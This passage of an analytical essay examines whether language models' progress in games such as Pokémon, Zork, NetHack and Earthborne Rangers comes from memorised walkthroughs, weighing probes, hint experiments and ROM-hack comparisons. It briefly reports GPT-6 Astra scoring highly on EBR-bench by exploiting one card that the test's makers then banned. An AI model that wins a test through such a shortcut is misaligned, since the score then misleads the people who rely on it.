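Across all eleven models, those that could reproduce more of the script generally played better. The correlation between similarity and game score was 0.77, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. This is consistent with the models using the script, but doesn't prove that they did. More capable models may both remember more text and reason better, which would produce a correlation even if none of them used the script in play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 reproduced the scripts about equally well, but o1 scored more than four times as much, so something other than memory also mattered.

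The researchers then tried to make memorised text less useful. They replaced the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and the main contradictions. They also told the models to forget the game, to explain the cause, evidence and effect behind each action, and to judge whether they had acted from memory or from reasoning.

After these changes, the correlation between similarity and score among six models fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer significant. The paper says the correlation disappeared, while conference slides by Hu, Huo and colleagues, *Lmgame Bench*, more accurately call it a drop. A correlation of 0.62 is still fairly high, and six models are too few to measure it precisely. The standard calculation gives a 95% range of about −0.4 to 0.95, which includes the original 0.87. The changes may well have reduced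 the models' reliance on memory, but these figures can't show that they did.

As further support, *lmgame-Bench* reports that the new rankings matched the quality of the models' reasoning. But o3, one of the six models being compared, judged that quality. The researchers also made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell whether the new names, the paraphrasing or the demand for explanations made the difference.

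Comparing each model's performance on original and reworded questions would be more informative. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does this with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by giving six models the original questions, then paraphrased versions, and then versions that refer to the subject only indirectly. Most of the models became less accurate as the wording moved away from the original. In law and ethics, average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points between the original and indirect versions, though some of the drop may have come from the indirect questions being harder to understand. A similar test for Ace Attorney would need a paraphrased case that people who had never played the game found no harder than the original.

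### Quizzes about adventure games

Asking a model questions about a game is simpler than asking it to reproduce a script. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tests models on 34 browser-based adventure games, most of which people can finish in under an hour. The researchers wrote ten questions about five of the games and compared the models' answers with walkthroughs. One question asked for a padlock's combination, and another asked what the player should do on reaching the main street in a Sherlock Holmes mystery.

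OpenAI's GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge on three of the ten questions, though its answers to all three were only partly right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed none. In the Sherlock Holmes game, the player gets a newspaper by talking to a boy in the street. GPT-4o mentioned the boy and the newspaper but suggested buying the paper in a shop, among other things. It could have partly remembered a walkthrough, but a model could also guess that a boy in a Victorian street is connected with newspapers. The padlock question is a better test because nobody could guess the four digits, and neither model knew them.

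The models' quiz answers didn't match how they played. GPT-4o partly knew about a tent in an escape-room game but didn't take the corresponding action when it played. Claude failed the question about the newspaper boy but took the right action in the game. With the same harness, GPT-4o reached 4.6% of the milestones across all 34 games and Claude 6.6%, so the model with more prior knowledge did slightly worse. *FlashAdventure* calls this a knowing-doing gap, a difference between what a model can state about a game and what it can do when playing. A quiz can therefore show that a model had knowledge available, but not that it used that knowledge.

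Newer probes have found far more knowledge of famous games. Ashok and colleagues asked leading models how to progress through four Pokémon games. The models were nearly perfect on the official games, Red and Crystal, but got less than 30% right on Brown and Prism, two fan-made games with little documentation. If the models had answered from general knowledge of how Pokémon games work, they should have done almost as well on the fan-made ones.

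In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead showed a model a screenshot of each game and asked it to name the game and describe how it works. The model did both for every game used in lmgame-Bench and Orak. It couldn't name any of the twelve new games the researchers had built, but it still described how half of them work.

That 50% is better explained by the model working out the rules from the pictures than by a reduced level of leakage, which is how Lin and colleagues treat it. Nobody had published anything about these games, and an experienced player can tell a good deal about what to do from a screenshot of a platform above a pit. If a model can describe half of a set of games that it can't have read about, correct descriptions of famous games are poor evidence of memorisation. Correctly naming the games is better evidence, since a model can't usually work out a title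 from a picture.

### What a failed quiz can't rule out

A model that does badly on a probe may still know the game, most simply because the researchers may have asked about the wrong things. If a model knows a quarter of the facts that a quiz might cover, there is about a 6% chance (0.75^10) that it knows none of the answers to ten randomly chosen questions. Claude's zero out of ten is therefore good evidence that it hadn't memorised complete walkthroughs of those five games, weaker evidence that it knew nothing about them, and hardly any evidence about the other 29.

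The model may also have the information without producing it in reply to a particular question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes between information a model has stored, information it can reach while working on a given task, and information it uses in its answer. The paper points to research on "unlearning", which tries to remove a concept from a trained model. Some methods stop the model from revealing the concept in its output but leave traces that researchers can recover.

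This matters for games because a written question and a screen give the model different cues. People often can't describe a route from memory but know where to turn when they reach the corner. Similarly, a model might fail to list the steps of a puzzle when asked but recall the next one when it sees the room. Claude's success with the newspaper boy could be an example, though Claude could equally have worked out what to do from the scene.

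Probes that look for exact wording can also miss what a model learned from paraphrases. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used such a probe on a set of test questions, giving models the first 60% of each question and measuring how closely their continuations matched the rest. The paper acknowledges that this kind of check detects only narrow memorisation and can't rule out wider exposure to writing on the same subject. A model that has read dozens of differently worded guides to FireRed may be unable to continue any of them and still know where to take the parcel. Researchers call this soft contamination, meaning that the training data contains material close in meaning to the test but no copy of it.

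One can sometimes rule out recall by looking at the situation rather than the model. *Gemini 2.5* describes a case from Pokémon Blue. On a sloping road that pushes the player downhill, Gemini's character got stuck on a square whose only exit was back up the slope. A person could escape by pressing the buttons quickly, but the harness's delay between presses made this impossible. After four hours of failed attempts, the model used Fly, a move that takes the player to a town they have already visited. Every guide to the game explains Fly, so the model didn't have to discover what the move does. But the trap existed only because of the harness, so the idea of using Fly there could not have come from a guide.

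## Does having a walkthrough let a model win?

The FireRed log shows that Fable 5 knew about the parcel before the game mentioned it, but it doesn't show whether this knowledge helped the model win the badge. Nobody can yet cleanly remove a guide from a model's weights to see how it would play without one. A simpler test is to put a guide in the prompt and compare how the same model plays with and without it.

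### Text adventures with and without hints

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 25 text adventures by Infocom, the leading publisher of such games in the 1980s. Each game describes places in words, and the player types commands to look around, pick things up and solve puzzles. Finishing one can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands.

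At each turn, the model received the full game history, wrote some brief reasoning and gave one command. It had no map, notes or other tools, but it could return to any earlier point in the game, much as players can by saving often. Each run stopped after 500 steps because Phan and colleagues found that longer runs added very little.

They measured progress with checkpoints at the puzzles and events that a player has to get past, rather than with the games' own points, which often reward exploration more than progress towards the end. A model's score on a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it reached, and its overall score is the average of these percentages across the 25 games.

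Every model played under two conditions. In one it had only the game, and in the other its prompt also contained Infocom's official hint booklets, known as InvisiClues. These are not walkthroughs. The hints come in stages, many of them are cryptic, and the player has to work out which one fits the current situation. Here are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Progress without hints (%) | Progress with hints (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
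|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 33.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 34.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.2 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0 | 18.1 | 6.1 |

These models are from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The hints roughly doubled the score for the best of them, but they didn't help every model equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini did about equally well without hints, yet Gemini gained almost four times as much from having them. A model's score without hints therefore doesn't show how well it can use a guide.

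The models playing without hints had probably read about these games too, since people have been posting solutions to Infocom's adventures for decades. The comparison is therefore between a model with whatever it remembers and the same model with the booklets added. If the models could have recalled the solutions, the booklets would have made little difference. A gain of more than 30 points suggests that, while playing, the models couldn't recall most of what they had read about the games. The hints would probably help a model that had never read about the games even more, since some of the 37.8% that GPT-5 reached without them may have come from memory.

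Even with the booklets, most models failed to finish most of the games. Phan and colleagues found many mistakes that no hint would have prevented. In *Wishbringer*, most models could climb a cliff but struggled to get down again, although they only had to reverse the directions already in their history. In *Zork I*, the models were wrong about which room they had dropped a matchbook in. As the history grew past 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the models became more likely to repeat old actions than to make a new plan.

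### A guide to an obscure board game

To measure how much a guide helps a model with no earlier knowledge of a game, researchers need a game that few people have written about. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose *Earthborne Rangers* for a test called EBR-bench partly because the game is obscure. In this board game, played almost entirely with cards, the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take a person two to four hours, and counts how many of 21 objectives the player achieves.

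The models play a digital version through text. They have the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, the map and a place to keep notes. By default, a model plays ten times and only the last two games count, because Epoch designed the test mainly to find out whether models learn from practice. In the guide experiment, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the models also received all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of.

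With the guide, models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model, or 10% to 17% of the total. They were still far below the experienced player, who had achieved 20. Epoch AI calls the effect modest, considering that the guide "essentially hands models the answer key".

Epoch's first guide gave advice rather than a walkthrough, but Epoch soon changed it. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the version introduced on 27 July 2026 recommends a specific deck of cards and gives explicit steps for scoring well. Epoch reports that this walkthrough had a larger effect but doesn't give the new figure. The original figure of 2 to 3.5 objectives therefore measures how much good advice helped the models of early summer 2026.

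The game's rules may explain why. Harm, which the game calls fatigue, removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and plays about 15 rounds in a day. A random player takes 3.5 per round and plays just over five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played fewer than eight.

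Advice like "keep fatigue low" is hard to follow because the player has to judge in every round which creatures and obstacles to deal with before going after an objective, and the models tended to rush ahead. By contrast, the player chooses a deck only once, before the game starts. Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might reach twice the maximum score of the weakest. If a guide names the strongest deck, a model can copy it exactly and get the full benefit without playing any better.

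In September, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than earlier models, largely by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the same card without seeing how much it could do. Epoch AI then banned it, because the test was meant to measure broader learning than finding "one weird trick". One line about that card might have helped an earlier model more than pages of sound advice. How much a guide helps seems to depend on how much of a game's difficulty comes from not knowing something that can be stated in a sentence.

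### A guide in the prompt and a guide in the weights

These experiments put the guide in the prompt, whereas the FireRed question is about guides a model read in training, and the two can have quite different effects.

A guide in the prompt is usually easier to use than one remembered from training. The model has every word of it, in order, and can match a room name on the screen to the same name in the text. The guide's presence in the prompt is also a sign that it is relevant. A remembered guide is partial and may be mixed with other sources, as when Gemini searched Pokémon Blue for the Tea, an item from FireRed. The model also has to recall the right fact at the right moment, often with only a picture or a short description to prompt it. An experiment that puts the guide in the prompt could therefore exaggerate how much a remembered guide helps.

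Reading walkthroughs in training could also help a model more than having one in its prompt. The model may have read hundreds of guides to the same game, along with forum posts in which players explain where they got stuck and how they got out, which is more than any experimenter would put in a prompt. A long guide in the prompt also lengthens the context, unlike one learned in training, and the TextQuests models made more mistakes as their context grew. The InvisiClues are also deliberately vague, while a walkthrough the model read in training may have given the exact command.

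The gain from hints in TextQuests therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how much a remembered walkthrough helps. Developers could measure this more directly with an obscure game such as *Earthborne Rangers*. They would train one copy of a model on a guide to the game, give a second copy the same guide in its prompt, give a third copy no guide, and have all three play. This wouldn't work with FireRed, because every copy would already have read about the game.

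### When public walkthroughs were not enough

Reading a walkthrough in training is not enough for a language model to win a game. One example is *Zork*, a text adventure first written at MIT in the 1970s, in which the player explores an underground maze of rooms, finds treasures and brings them back to a display case in a house. In a chart from *Playing With AI* that Aiken (2026) reproduces in *zork-bench*, the models tested averaged about 50 points out of 350. Aiken points out that every kind of guide to the game has been online for decades, and that models trained on so much of the internet ought to finish it at the first attempt.

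Aiken built a harness to investigate this. In runs of 500 turns, most models collected only a couple of treasures and discovered fewer than half of the rooms. In some runs, Aiken gave the model a complete map from the start, which is a large part of what a guide provides. Results with the map varied widely between models, and Aiken suspects that the amount of text it added to the context was a problem.

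Aiken also held an event where people who had never played *Zork* tried it for an hour. They got no further than the models, and Claude Sonnet did better than they did. But these beginners hadn't read a walkthrough, and a player who really had the solution to hand should have got much further than them.

At least once, a model recalled the solution to a puzzle while playing. *Zork* has a "loud room", where noise stops the player from doing much until they type "echo". Aiken describes a model walking in and typing "echo" immediately, with no sign of having worked it out. This is good evidence of recall, because the command is so odd that hardly anyone would try it first.

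A remembered walkthrough is easy to use in the loud room, because the room has a distinctive name and the solution is a single word that works whatever the player has done before. Most instructions in a walkthrough depend on the player's situation. An instruction to go north and then east is right only for a player standing exactly where the writer stood, and perhaps only if the player is carrying a lamp. After one detour, the next line of the guide no longer applies, and the player has to work out where to rejoin it, which requires keeping track of a position and a list of possessions over hundreds of turns. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary of the project by its researchers, reports that all the leading models they tested struggled in *Zork*'s maze, where the whole difficulty is keeping track of one's position.

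NetHack is an even more extreme case. BALROG, a set of game tests for language models, includes the *NetHack Learning Environment* and measures how far each model progresses towards winning. The best result in the early tests was 1.57%, by OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model. NetHack's wiki was already comprehensive by then, and the models could answer questions about the game far better than they could play it.

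Kenny, who spent much of 2026 trying to get language models to win NetHack, describes the same gap between knowing and doing. A model can explain perfectly how to manage its possessions or deal with a particular monster, and then fail to apply that knowledge. Playing a game makes very different demands from answering a question. Suppose someone asks a model whether it is safe to eat the body of a monster that died long ago. The question points to the danger, so the model only has to answer no. In play, the character is hungry, there is a body on the floor, and nothing on the screen prompts the model to consider its age. The model has to remember when the monster died and realise that this matters. It has to do so every time, because eating one unsafe body can end the game.

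Claude began playing Pokémon Red on a public stream in early 2025 and first finished the game in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7. Before then, successive models spent long periods lost in a cave called Mt. Moon and in the Silph Co. office building, although maps of both have been published since the 1990s. At one point, Claude repeatedly let its whole team faint, apparently to reach somewhere other than the last place it had healed, although any guide would have shown that this wouldn't work.

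The models improved gradually rather than through a single breakthrough. They got better at remembering what they had tried, understanding where they were, and giving up on ideas that weren't working. False beliefs in the notes were especially harmful.

### Was memory therefore irrelevant to the later wins?

This history doesn't necessarily mean that memory had little to do with the later successes. Earlier models failed even though the walkthroughs were already available, but the improvement since then may not have come from better play.

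The argument shows that having read a walkthrough was not enough to win, but it doesn't show that the later models could have won without one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model gets past an obstacle only if it knows what to do and manages to do it, and that these are independent. An early model that knows what to do at 80% of the obstacles and can carry it out 30% of the time gets past 24% of them. A later model with the same knowledge that can carry it out 90% of the time gets past 72%.

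The later model improves on the early one entirely because it plays better, but having read about the game is still essential to its result. If it had never read about the game and could work out what to do at only 30% of the obstacles, it would get past 27% of them, hardly more than the early model.

The TextQuests scores fit this picture quite well. The weakest models gained 6 to 10 points from the hints and the strongest gained around 30 or more, as expected if a guide mainly helps models that can act on it. What models have read may therefore matter more as they become more capable. This trend has a limit, because a model that could solve every puzzle unaided would gain only time from a guide. In 2025 even the best models were far from that point. It is impossible to tell from the with-hints score alone whether the leading models of late 2026 have reached it.

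The argument from past failures also depends on later models remembering no more than earlier ones, which is doubtful. In the *FlashAdventure* quiz, models from early 2025 showed almost no knowledge of five small adventure games, while Ashok and colleagues found the leading models of 2026 nearly perfect on questions about the official Pokémon games. The two tests used different games and different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure the change. But larger models trained on more text tend to retain more of it. Claude's struggles on the public stream also prompted a lot of commentary about where a language model gets stuck in Pokémon Red, and later models may have learned from it.

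It is easier to hold memory constant when comparing a single model's results at different difficulty settings. *Slay the Spire* is a card game in which the player fights through a tower whose layout changes every game, with about 20 levels of added difficulty. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the leading models could barely win a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Whatever a model has read about the cards is the same at both settings, so the difference must come from how much skill each setting requires, although the model might not win at either without that reading.

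The long record of failure supports Karten and colleagues' view that memorising a guide doesn't easily lead to good play. It gives much less support to the claim that the guide contributes nothing to a win. In the earlier worked example, the record is a reason to lower the probability that a model unable to handle unfamiliar games would finish a documented one, but not to almost zero, because a model may be good at carrying out known solutions and poor at finding new ones.

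### How GPT-6 Astra won NetHack

NetHack is a harder test of this than Pokémon, because knowing the solution helps less and mistakes have worse consequences. To win, the player has to descend through a dungeon to Moloch's Sanctum at the bottom, take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest, and carry it back up. The player then crosses the Elemental Planes to the Astral Plane, finds which altar belongs to the character's god, and offers the Amulet on it. The character becomes a demigod, so players call winning "ascending".

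In January 2026, Kenny wrote about building a harness for NetHack and watching various models struggle. Kenny was convinced at the time that a model would succeed only if a person designed the harness in great detail, so that the model always had exactly the right information. Kenny had played on and off for years without winning, and ended the post by wondering whether a language model would win first.

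GPT-6 Astra won without the carefully designed harness, using one it wrote itself. Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness gave Astra the text of the game's screen with some added structure, and let it send several actions together without blindly repeating a key. Small programs handled the tedious parts of play, and files stored the model's memory so that it didn't have to rely on one enormous conversation.

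Astra played NetHack 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server that keeps its own record of each game. Its character, CodexDelver, was a dwarven Valkyrie, a kind of warrior. Astra came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. As far as Kenny could establish, no language model had won the game before.

The run was also open-book. Kenny describes it as "Open book, including the source", meaning that the model had access to NetHack's source code. The code contains every rule of the game exactly, including the odds of rare events that players might take years to notice, so a model with access to it doesn't need to have memorised the wiki. The win is therefore almost useless as evidence of unaided discovery, at least of the rules.

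People play this way too. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, call reading the source code "practically a rite of passage" for devoted players, because the game explains so little.

Ryan and colleagues are less impressed by the run itself. They describe the wins by earlier bots and by Astra as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. They also have a product to promote, since they work for Antithesis, a software-testing company whose system searches through possible courses of a game and now finds a way to win nearly 80% of NetHack dungeons within five minutes. But their criticism is reasonable, because one win doesn't show that Astra could win regularly or with a weaker character.

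The three attempts provide a rough check on how much luck was involved. If Astra's chance of winning a game were only 1%, it would have had about a 3% chance of winning at least one of three. At 10% per game, that chance would be 27%, and at 50% it would be 88%. So the result makes a very low win rate unlikely, but is consistent with both a fairly low one and a high one. The near miss on the first attempt is also evidence against pure luck. But people whose models died early in the dungeon had less reason to write about it, so a reader who sees only the successful project will overestimate the chances.

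The run also can't show how much the references contributed. Unlike the models that struggled in January, Astra wrote its own harness and could consult the source code. It was also a newer model. Any of these differences could explain why it did better. Running Astra again on the same harness without the references would help separate these factors, but Astra could still use whatever it remembered from the wiki, and the harness might already contain rules it had looked up while writing it.

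### What a guide can provide when the world is random

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so a player can't learn from a guide where the stairs are. The items vary too. For example, the game reassigns potion colours each time, so a potion's colour doesn't indicate what it does. A model that had memorised every move of a thousand winning games would still die quickly if it repeated one of them.

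The rules and the series of goals, however, are the same in every game. A player can learn from a guide that the Amulet is at the bottom and has to be taken to a particular altar, which few people would guess. A guide can also list the monsters that a character should never touch and ways to identify an unknown potion without drinking it. The player then has to recognise when each piece of advice applies, in a situation that no guide's writer has seen.

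Access to the source code can blur the distinction between fixed rules and random dungeons. A computer usually produces "random" numbers with a formula, so anyone who works out the formula's current state can predict the next numbers. Ryan and colleagues recount that in 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ used such predictions to win NetHack extremely quickly with a Tourist, one of the weakest characters. The bot had something close to a walkthrough for a dungeon that nobody had ever seen. The game's maintainers soon closed the loophole. A win that took 37,140 turns doesn't look like the result of such a trick.

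*Minecraft* also creates a new world for each game, but a general guide could still have helped with parts of the run by Faldor and colleagues. Every route to the Ender Dragon passes through much the same steps: stone tools, iron tools, a portal to a second dimension called the Nether, certain items from the monsters there, and an underground stronghold with a portal to the dragon. Guides explain this order, which doesn't depend on the map. The four Gemini agents had stone tools after 6 minutes, iron tools after 14, and a Nether portal after an hour and 42 minutes.

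The agents reached the dragon's dimension after 13 hours and 33 minutes, and then needed about as long again to win the fight. By the end, they had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Because death in Minecraft isn't permanent, they could learn from losing the fight without having to start a new game after each death, as they would have in NetHack.

GPT-6 Astra did worse at Minecraft than at NetHack. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any earlier AI system in a 141-hour test but didn't finish. After a monster called a Creeper blew it up, it started growing vegetables. Players have documented Minecraft at least as thoroughly as NetHack, so a lack of guides can't explain why the same model won one game and gave up on the other. The set-ups were different, though, and a text-based world may be easier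 for Astra to read and act in.

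## What happens when the game is changed or has only just come out?

In the hint experiments, researchers gave a guide to models that had probably read one already. The opposite experiment keeps the model, the harness and the type of game the same, but uses a game whose guides the model can't have read. If the model plays much worse, the missing guides are one possible reason. Researchers can alter a well-known game for this, or use a new release before anybody has written much about it.

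Both approaches still test a model that has been trained on relevant text. In an altered Pokémon game, what the model learned about battles, healing and shops in general still applies, and only the facts specific to the original game, such as where the towns are and what happens next, stop being useful. The comparison also requires two games of about equal difficulty, which few tests so far have used.

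### Altered chess and scrambled alphabets

Researchers were testing language models on familiar and altered tasks before the models could play long games. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave models ordinary tasks and "counterfactual" versions, which need the same skill but change one of the usual assumptions. In the chess task, the model has to decide whether the first few moves of a game are all legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops start on each other's squares.

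In ordinary chess, White can advance the king's pawn and then move the bishop from f1 to e2, one square diagonally. In the altered game, f1 holds a knight, which can't make that move. A model that only remembers normal openings would probably accept the opening as legal, while one that applies the rules should reject it. The researchers also asked the model where the bishops start in the altered game. If it answers correctly but still misjudges the opening, it has understood the change but failed to reason from it. Across the paper's tasks, models did consistently worse on the altered versions than on the ordinary ones, though they kept some of their ability.

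Researchers disagree about how to interpret such a drop. Two commentaries used tasks with a scrambled alphabet to challenge earlier claims that language models can reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that the models can handle scrambled alphabets too. People would presumably also be slower with an alphabet they had never used. A lower score on an altered task is therefore weak evidence of recitation unless we know how much harder the change makes the task for a player who can reason.

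### The same model in FireRed and in a new ROM hack

After finding the parcel in Fable 5's notes, Hu promised to run the same model on a map it couldn't reproduce from memory. Hu chose *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a Chinese translation of a Spanish ROM hack from January 2026. The player is a recruit in Team Rocket, the criminal gang that the hero fights in the official games. The story starts at the gang's base on Five Island and eventually covers four regions.

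Hu kept the harness, the prompt and the limit of 2,000 turns. *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu's article about the run, compares it with the FireRed run of a month earlier:

| | FireRed | Team Rocket hack |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, partway along Route 3 | Middle of the prologue's first mission |
| Equivalent human play | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
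| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable 5 got about a third as far in the hack as in FireRed, while writing 80% more and costing 54% more. Taking the middle of each range, it cost about $27 per hour of equivalent human play in FireRed and $136 in the hack.

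The model had most of its trouble with navigation. At turn 456, it faced a building with a red roof and a Poké Ball emblem. It said the building looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams, and then walked on east to look for a warehouse. More than a thousand turns later, it received a side quest and noted that it needed to see a chef in the island's Pokémon Center. It went back to the Rocket base instead, and at turn 1,968 it was still guessing in its notes where the Center might be.

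The model did learn from playing. It lost to a fellow recruit, wrote down a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It worked out that its creatures could cross light blue water but not dark blue water. When characters kept repeating themselves, it concluded that the story didn't yet allow it to go further that way and that it should try another direction. It updated its notes about as often as in FireRed, and the proportion of repeated frames was hardly higher, so it wasn't just stuck against a wall. But it couldn't work out where the next part of the story was, and often found it by accident.

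### How much of the gap comes from the missing guides

Hu presents the table as a rough measure of how much memorised walkthroughs help, but says that it isn't a clean experiment. The figure of one third is also approximate, because the amounts of human play are Hu's estimates. The two ranges allow a ratio anywhere from 2.5 (150 minutes against 60) to 4.5 (180 against 40).

Hu also estimates that the model completed about 10% of FireRed's main story but only 1% of the hack's. This tenfold gap adds little evidence about the model, because most of the extra difference comes from the hack's length. FireRed takes a person about 25 hours, and the hack takes at least 60 to 80.

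The count of "blocked" needs a similar correction. The harness couldn't detect collisions, so the count measures how often the word appears in the model's own writing, and the model wrote far more in the hack. The raw count more than tripled from FireRed to the hack, while the rate roughly doubled, from about 0.5 to 1.0 per thousand output tokens. Using the rate may correct too much, because getting stuck probably made the model write more.

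The bigger problem is that the hack may be harder. It opens in a warehouse maze, which Hu describes as far nastier than Pallet Town, the quiet village where FireRed begins. Measuring progress in hours of human play partly corrects for this, because a maze slows people down too. But a maze could slow a model much more than a person if reading a map from pixels is the model's weakest skill.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true gap is a factor of 3.3. If the warehouse would make any model take 1.5 times as long, whatever it had read, the missing guides account for the remaining factor of 2.2. If the warehouse would make it take three times as long, they account for almost nothing. One run of each game can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, or even how much two runs of the same game would differ.

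Hu's claim that the model had "zero knowledge" of the hack is also overstated. The hack's makers put the player's base in a warehouse that the hero raids late in the official FireRed. Fable 5 remembered that the original warehouse had doors with passwords and used this in its reasoning. The menus and battles also come from the official game, so the model didn't learn them from scratch, as Hu suggests it did. Hu infers from the hack's age and obscurity that the training text contained nothing about it, which is likely but not certain.

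All three points mean that the model had more help than Hu's label implies, so it might have done even worse in a game with no connection to FireRed. The comparison and the parcel note make it likely that what Fable 5 had read about Kanto sped it up considerably, but Hu's conclusion that its ease in official games "owes half its credit" to guides is more precise than the evidence allows.

### Pokémon Crystal, a documented game that went badly

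Hu had already run Fable 5 on *Pokémon Crystal*, also in Chinese and on the same harness. The model never got past Route 29, the first road out of the starting town. The session lasted 763 turns, and the game restarted from the beginning three times. Each time, the model kept its notes but lost its progress. It correctly worked out that the ledges on the road can be crossed only downwards, tested the gaps one by one and recorded which ones failed. It was still trying when Hu's budget ran out. In FireRed, it had crossed the first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278.

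A lack of guides can't explain this, because Crystal is an official game from 2000 with plenty of walkthroughs. Hu suggests that the model's memory of Crystal was less precise. It included the need to go to Cherrygrove City and run an errand for a man called Mr. Pokémon, but nothing like the detailed script the model seemed to have for FireRed.

That may be true, though Ashok and colleagues found that leading models answered questions about Crystal almost as well as questions about Red. It is also possible that the model remembered the game well but couldn't see the gap in the ledges. It was already trying to head west along Route 29, which is the direction most walkthroughs would give. Earlier models had also done badly at Crystal. Hu cites VideoGameBench, a test in which models play in real time from raw screenshots, where the leading models had completed between 0% and 0.9% of the game.

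The three attempts were also short, averaging about 250 turns. In FireRed, the model spent more than a thousand turns between delivering the parcel and reaching Pewter City, so it might have crossed Route 29 with more turns.

The Crystal run makes the result from the hack harder to interpret. If Fable 5 can fail on the first road of a famous game, its slow progress in an obscure one may have a cause other than not having read about it. Hu has proposed quizzing several models on obscure details of FireRed, such as which creature a particular boy on Route 3 uses first, to find out whether Anthropic's model knows an unusual amount about the game. Similar questions about Crystal would also test Hu's explanation of what happened on Route 29.

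### Rearranging Kanto

A better comparison would be a version of FireRed with the same engine and look but a secretly rearranged map, which Hu plans to try next. If Viridian City were moved from north of Pallet Town to the east, a model that relied on memorized directions would go the wrong way.

This would remove the main weakness of the comparison with the hack, since the battles, menus and map style would stay the same. The designer would still have to check that the new layout was no harder, ideally by timing people who had never played either version.

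However, this test can overstate how much guides helped, because a model with false memories is worse off than a model with none. In an invented example, a model needs 1,800 turns to win the first badge with correct memories of the map, 4,000 with no memories of it, and 5,000 with wrong ones. The model would take 3,200 more turns in the rearranged game than in the original, but reading guides would have saved it only 2,200. It would lose the other 1,000 by following directions for a different map. Gemini's long search for the Tea in Pokémon Blue shows that this loss can be large.

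A third version could separate the two effects. It would keep the rearranged map but rename and redraw the towns, characters and creatures so that nothing on the screen resembled Kanto. Comparing the two rearranged versions would show how much false memories hurt the model's play, and comparing the third version with the original would give a better estimate of how much the guide helps. At the prices Hu paid, ten runs of 2,000 turns on each of the three versions would cost about $2,200 to $3,400.

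ROM hacks differ in which parts of a model's knowledge of the original game they make useless. In the project that *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) describes, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue and then went on to *Yellow Legacy*, an altered version of Pokémon Yellow. Most of the changes that Pokémon Legacy's *About Yellow Legacy* lists are to battles. Opponents choose their moves more cleverly, and a hard mode bans items in battle and limits how strong the player's team can be before each gym. These changes make it hard to win by training for hours until the opponents are no threat, which is one way a poor player can get through a Pokémon game. But directions from an ordinary Yellow walkthrough would probably still lead to most of the right places. A win at *Yellow Legacy* would therefore be good evidence that a model can adapt its tactics, but much weaker evidence that it can find its way without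 a guide.

### A sequel that came out in March 2026

A sequel is another way to get a partly new game. *Slay the Spire 2* came out in early access in March 2026, which means its developer, Mega Crit, sells it while still working on it, according to Godot's *Slay the Spire 2*. As in the first game, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through the tower. Three of the first game's characters return: the Ironclad, the Silent and the Defect. A player's page of notes, *slay the spire 2*, lists the Regent and the Necrobinder as new.

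A model that has read about the first game therefore starts the sequel with a good deal of useful knowledge. It may know that a deck needs a way to deal damage early, and how the Ironclad gains strength. It has to learn what the new cards do and how the new bosses fight from the game itself.

How long this remains true depends on when each model's training text ends. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, so it can't have read anything players wrote after the sequel's launch. By May, a public database listed 576 cards, 293 relics (items with lasting effects) and 115 monsters. GPT-6 Astra, a model from later in the year, could have trained on that database and on months of strategy guides. Some of those guides would be out of date, though, because the sequel's first major update made big changes to its progression, economy and core systems, according to GosuGamers.

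### Old and new characters in the same game

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* tested Claude almost as soon as the sequel came out. A modification to the game turned everything a player would see into text, including each card's exact effect. Claude could also keep notes from one game to the next.

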